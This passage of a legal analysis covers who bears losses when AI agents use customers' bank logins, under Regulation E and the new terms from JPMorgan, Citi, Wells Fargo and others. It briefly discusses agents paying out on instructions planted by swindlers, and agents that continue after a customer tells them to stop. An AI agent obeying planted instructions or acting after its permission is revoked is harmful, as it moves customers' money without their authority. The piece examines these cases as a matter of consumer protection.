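| The agent pays the former landlord after she has told the bank to cut it off | The bank | Settled for a human helper, and should hold for an agent that a company runs |

When the agent misreads the customer's instruction and pays her former landlord, she can still ask him to return the money. He has no right to keep it, but if he refuses, she has to pursue him herself.

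The hardest case is a transfer the agent makes because a swindler planted an instruction for it. The customer could argue that the swindler initiated the transfer and that she never gave him her password. The CFPB's comments offer some support, because they treat a cash machine withdrawal as unauthorized when a robber forces the customer to make it, even though she presses the buttons herself.

The bank could reply that the agent, not the swindler, had the password and made the payment, just as the daughter might pay a fake invoice from her father's account. People who are tricked into sending money usually have no claim under Regulation E, because they initiated the transfer. It would be odd to protect a customer better when a swindler tricks her agent than when he tricks her directly. The bank probably has the stronger argument under the present wording, though a court might be reluctant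 to apply a comment about relatives and co-workers to a criminal's attack.

If a thief steals a password that the customer gave to the agent's developer, the thief's transfer doesn't fit the exclusion, because the customer didn't give him the password. In 2021, the CFPB published answers to banks' questions in which it also treated a transfer as unauthorized when a thief had broken into the customer's computer and watched her enter her login. The industry source in the story Dunya News carried therefore went too far in saying that a transaction can't be unauthorized if the customer shared her credentials.

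### Telling the bank, not just the agent

The exclusion ends when the customer notifies the bank, which she can do by phone, in person or in writing. The bank should bear the loss from any transfer the agent makes after that. Telling only the developer, or switching the agent off in its own settings, does not end the exclusion.

She should still tell the developer. An unauthorized transfer is one made without actual authority, so if she leaves the agent with a standing instruction to pay the rent, the bank could argue that the agent still had her permission. She also has no claim if the transfer benefits her, as it would if the agent she has cut off pays the right landlord the right amount of rent.

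Once a customer notifies her bank that an agent is no longer authorized, the bank bears the loss if the agent gets into her account again, even though the bank may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. The sensible response is for the bank to make her change her password at once.

Wells Fargo's May agreement treated a human helper's transactions as authorized until the bank had had a "reasonable opportunity to act" on the customer's notice, unless the law provided otherwise. Regulation E's exclusion has no such grace period. If an agent sent $2,000 ten minutes after the customer called to give notice, she might bear the loss under the contract, but the bank would bear it under the regulation.

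### What a contract can't take away

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars any agreement that waives a right it gives consumers, although a bank may promise them more than the act requires. So a bank can't turn a thief's transfer into an authorized one by defining it that way in its terms.

OBA (2022), a bankers' trade association, wrote that the CFPB's reading of the liability rules in its 2021 answers was "not favorable for banks". It also explained that the answers were meant to clarify existing law, not make new rules.

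A bank may, however, write the existing exclusion into its contract. Much of the contract language the banks added this autumn does that, so only the terms that go further are worth examining.

### The new terms

JPMorgan changed its terms on 27 October, and four other banks followed with new terms or warnings in November. The table draws on Colliander's article and on 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, a Korean account of Citi's changes.

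| Bank | Change | What the bank puts on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | New terms for digital services, 27 October | All risks and losses from letting in an outside AI, including actions nobody intended |
| Citi | New clause in its online user agreement, week of 16 November | Everything the agent does, and whatever others do with a login that leaks from it |
| PNC | New terms, 18 November | The actions of any outside agent she lets in |
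| Citizens | Email to customers, week of 16 November | Everything an AI assistant does in the account |
| Wells Fargo | New section of its online agreement, 24 November | Everything the agent does, with a duty to keep proof that she revoked its access |

Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, wrote that the banks are telling customers they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or gets hacked. This fairly describes the banks' message, but not the law. JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo all make their terms subject to applicable law, which includes Regulation E and its ban on waivers.

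### Wells Fargo's proof of revocation

Wells Fargo's summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), warns that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The full agreement, as quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), is firmer and treats an agent's transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". The agreement covers about 70 million digital customers and any software that acts for them, which could include a scheduled bookkeeping script.

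In May, Wells Fargo already treated all actions by a customer's human helper as authorized, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited that. The November section applies much the same rule to software.

But the bank lets a customer appoint a human "delegate", who gets a separate username and password and either "View Only" access or permission to make certain transactions too. The bank knows who is logging in and can remove the delegate without locking out the customer. It hasn't announced an equivalent for agents, though an agent with its own login would be much easier to supervise than one using the customer's password. Wells Fargo has reserved the right to require customers to register their agents, which could be a first step toward separate logins.

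The agreement goes further than before on manipulation and proof. It makes the customer responsible when an agent acts on manipulated inputs, including planted instructions. A court might reach the same result under Regulation E, but the bank's contract can't determine the court's decision.

The customer must also revoke an agent's permission in time, keep evidence that she did so and show it to the bank on request. American Banker, which first reported the requirement, said Wells Fargo appeared to be the first bank to link liability to such proof. A spokesperson said customers can grant and withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. That is a reasonable ground for requesting evidence, but not for denying a refund to a customer who has notified the bank and lost her screenshot, because the act puts the burden of proof on the bank.

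Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer does everything right and can show that she told the agent to stop, but it continues. Under Regulation E, the bank should bear the loss if the customer also told the bank, but she probably bears it if she told only the agent, however good her evidence. The most useful record for her to keep is of her call or message to Wells Fargo.

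### Citi and the leaked password

Of the five banks' clauses, Citi's puts the most responsibility on the customer. If a customer gives an agent her login and the login leaks to other people or agents, Citi treats what they do as authorized by her. 송 also reports that Citi accepts no duty to check whether an agent's actions match its instructions, and that the customer is responsible when the agent misunderstands them. A Citi spokesperson said the bank wanted customers to understand the risks and to know that they were responsible for activity through agents they gave access to.

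The part about misunderstandings is close to what the CFPB's comment already provides for human helpers, but the part about leaks is not. A thief who takes the password from an agent's storage is a stranger, and the customer hasn't given him anything. If Citi relied on this clause to refuse her a refund, it would probably be asking her to give up a right that the act doesn't let her waive. The clause makes an exception for applicable law, which may well override the part about theft by hackers.

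Such a clause can still save a bank money. A customer who reads that she is responsible for a hacker's actions may never ask for a refund. If she does ask and the bank refuses, she may find it hard to get a ruling. Wells Fargo's agreement, for example, requires private arbitration for most disputes and bars class actions. A customer who lost $2,000 would have to argue her case alone, and even if she won, the decision wouldn't bind the bank in the next customer's case.

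As of late November, no court or regulator had decided whether an AI agent counts as a helper to whom the customer gave access. Courts may eventually decide, perhaps in a regulator's lawsuit or a case involving a bank that doesn't insist on arbitration. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

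### Terms for agents the banks block

In October, Citi said it did not allow outside agents to log in to customer accounts. In November, it wrote rules for customers whose agents log in anyway. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) described the new agreement as a caution against using agents on the bank's platforms, which is milder than a ban.

The new terms are written on the assumption that some agents will get in. JPMorgan's terms bar third parties from logging in with a customer's credentials, then assign the losses to any customer who lets one in anyway. The second rule matters only for agents that get in, since a customer can't lose money through an agent that the bank has stopped at the login page. The two rules are consistent, and they fit a bank that blocks only the agents it detects.

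Citi's and Wells Fargo's terms seem to allow for more than the occasional agent that gets past the banks' controls. Citi may share a customer's information, including sensitive details, with an agent the customer has given access. According to Wells Fargo's summary, the customer likewise authorizes the bank to share what the tool needs to work. Both banks also keep the right to block agents. These provisions would suit a future where the banks admit some agents and refuse others, although they would also cover existing read-only connections. Wells Fargo had announced no policy of its own in October, so its terms are the clearest evidence of its position, and they don't amount to a ban.

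The terms also weaken the argument for the October rule that agents are too risky for the bank as well as for its clients. If the customer bears the losses from an agent's mistakes, the bank's risk is much smaller and the customer's is larger. A bank that can pass on these losses also has less reason to spend money on detecting agents, though it would still have some because of hackers, complaints and the customers who have given notice.

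Citi's new terms don't apply to its own AI agents, so a customer who wants help with her bills has a good reason to choose the bank's agent over Muse.

### What the developer might owe

The customer may have a claim against the company that made the agent, even if she has none against her bank. 财联社 noted that no federal law sets out how developers, businesses and users should share such losses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September that AI labs should not get immunity from liability, and that the best way to ensure safety was to make developers responsible for their products.

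Under Bessent's position, customers could still sue, but they would have to show that the developer broke a promise or was careless. Consumer software contracts usually limit what the developer owes, and users give agents loose instructions. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University whom Colliander quotes from Wired, said that consumers approve goals, not every click. If the customer had said only "take care of my rent", the developer could argue that paying a saved landlord was a reasonable reading.

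Regulation E might give her a better claim. OBA explained in its advice on payment apps that the regulation can apply to a company that doesn't hold the customer's account if the company issues its own means of access, such as an app login, and has no agreement with the bank about the transfers. Such a company takes on most of a bank's duties under the regulation, including refunding unauthorized transfers.

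An agent that pays bills with a shared password looks quite similar. The customer reaches it through the developer's own login, and the bank has no agreement with the developer. If a court accepted the comparison, a developer might have to refund a customer after a thief took over her account with the agent. It might also have to correct its agent's mistakes, because banks must correct "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorized ones. A developer would reply that it sells a general assistant, not a payment service. Nobody appears to have tested the point.

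The customer can't use this route if the developer signs an agreement with the bank about the transfers. Bank of America wants to settle liability before it lets agents pay, and any contract it reaches with a developer should specify who refunds the customer. Otherwise the contract could make her connection safer but leave her without a possible claim.

### What officials want

Regulators privately welcomed the October blocks when most of the new contract terms were still a month away, so their approval isn't evidence that they accept Citi's clause on leaked passwords. Albu reported that officials also thought the law may need to clarify how customers authorize autonomous systems to make transactions and who is liable when something goes wrong.

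In the fall of 2025, almost a year before Muse, the Consumer Bankers Association, a lobby group, held a symposium on consumer protection when agents make payments. *Agentic AI Payments*, its paper on the symposium, has a chapter on what existing law covers and where it has gaps.

The CFPB could close the most important gap without Congress by adding an official comment on whether an agent's developer counts as someone to whom the customer furnished her password, and on what happens when an outsider misleads the agent. The act protects banks that follow such comments in good faith, so they would have a strong incentive to comply. But the comment could adopt the banks' view, which would leave customers with little beyond their right to give notice.

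### Section 1033 and payments

In October 2024, the CFPB issued a rule under Section 1033, the part of the Dodd-Frank Act that gives consumers the right to their account data. Banks sued almost at once. In August 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, reopened the rule and asked for comments on whether banks may charge for data and who may act as a consumer's representative. A federal court in Kentucky then barred the bureau from enforcing the 2024 rule while it reconsidered, so the rule was still on hold at the start of 2026.

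The bureau's definition of "representative" could matter a great deal for agents. If the bureau limited the term to people with a formal duty to the consumer, such as a trustee or someone with a power of attorney, a bank could refuse to share data with Muse without violating Section 1033. A broader definition would make read-only access a right instead of something banks grant to providers they choose.

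Neither version would require a bank to let an agent pay. The 2024 rule comes closest, because it covers the information needed to start a payment to or from a checking account. The bank would have to share the account number, or a substitute that also works for ACH debits, but it would not have to accept a payment order from the agent.

The 2024 rule also left open who pays when such a transfer goes wrong. Banks had asked the CFPB to assign liability among banks, data intermediaries and apps. The bureau declined and left the matter to Regulation E and private contracts.
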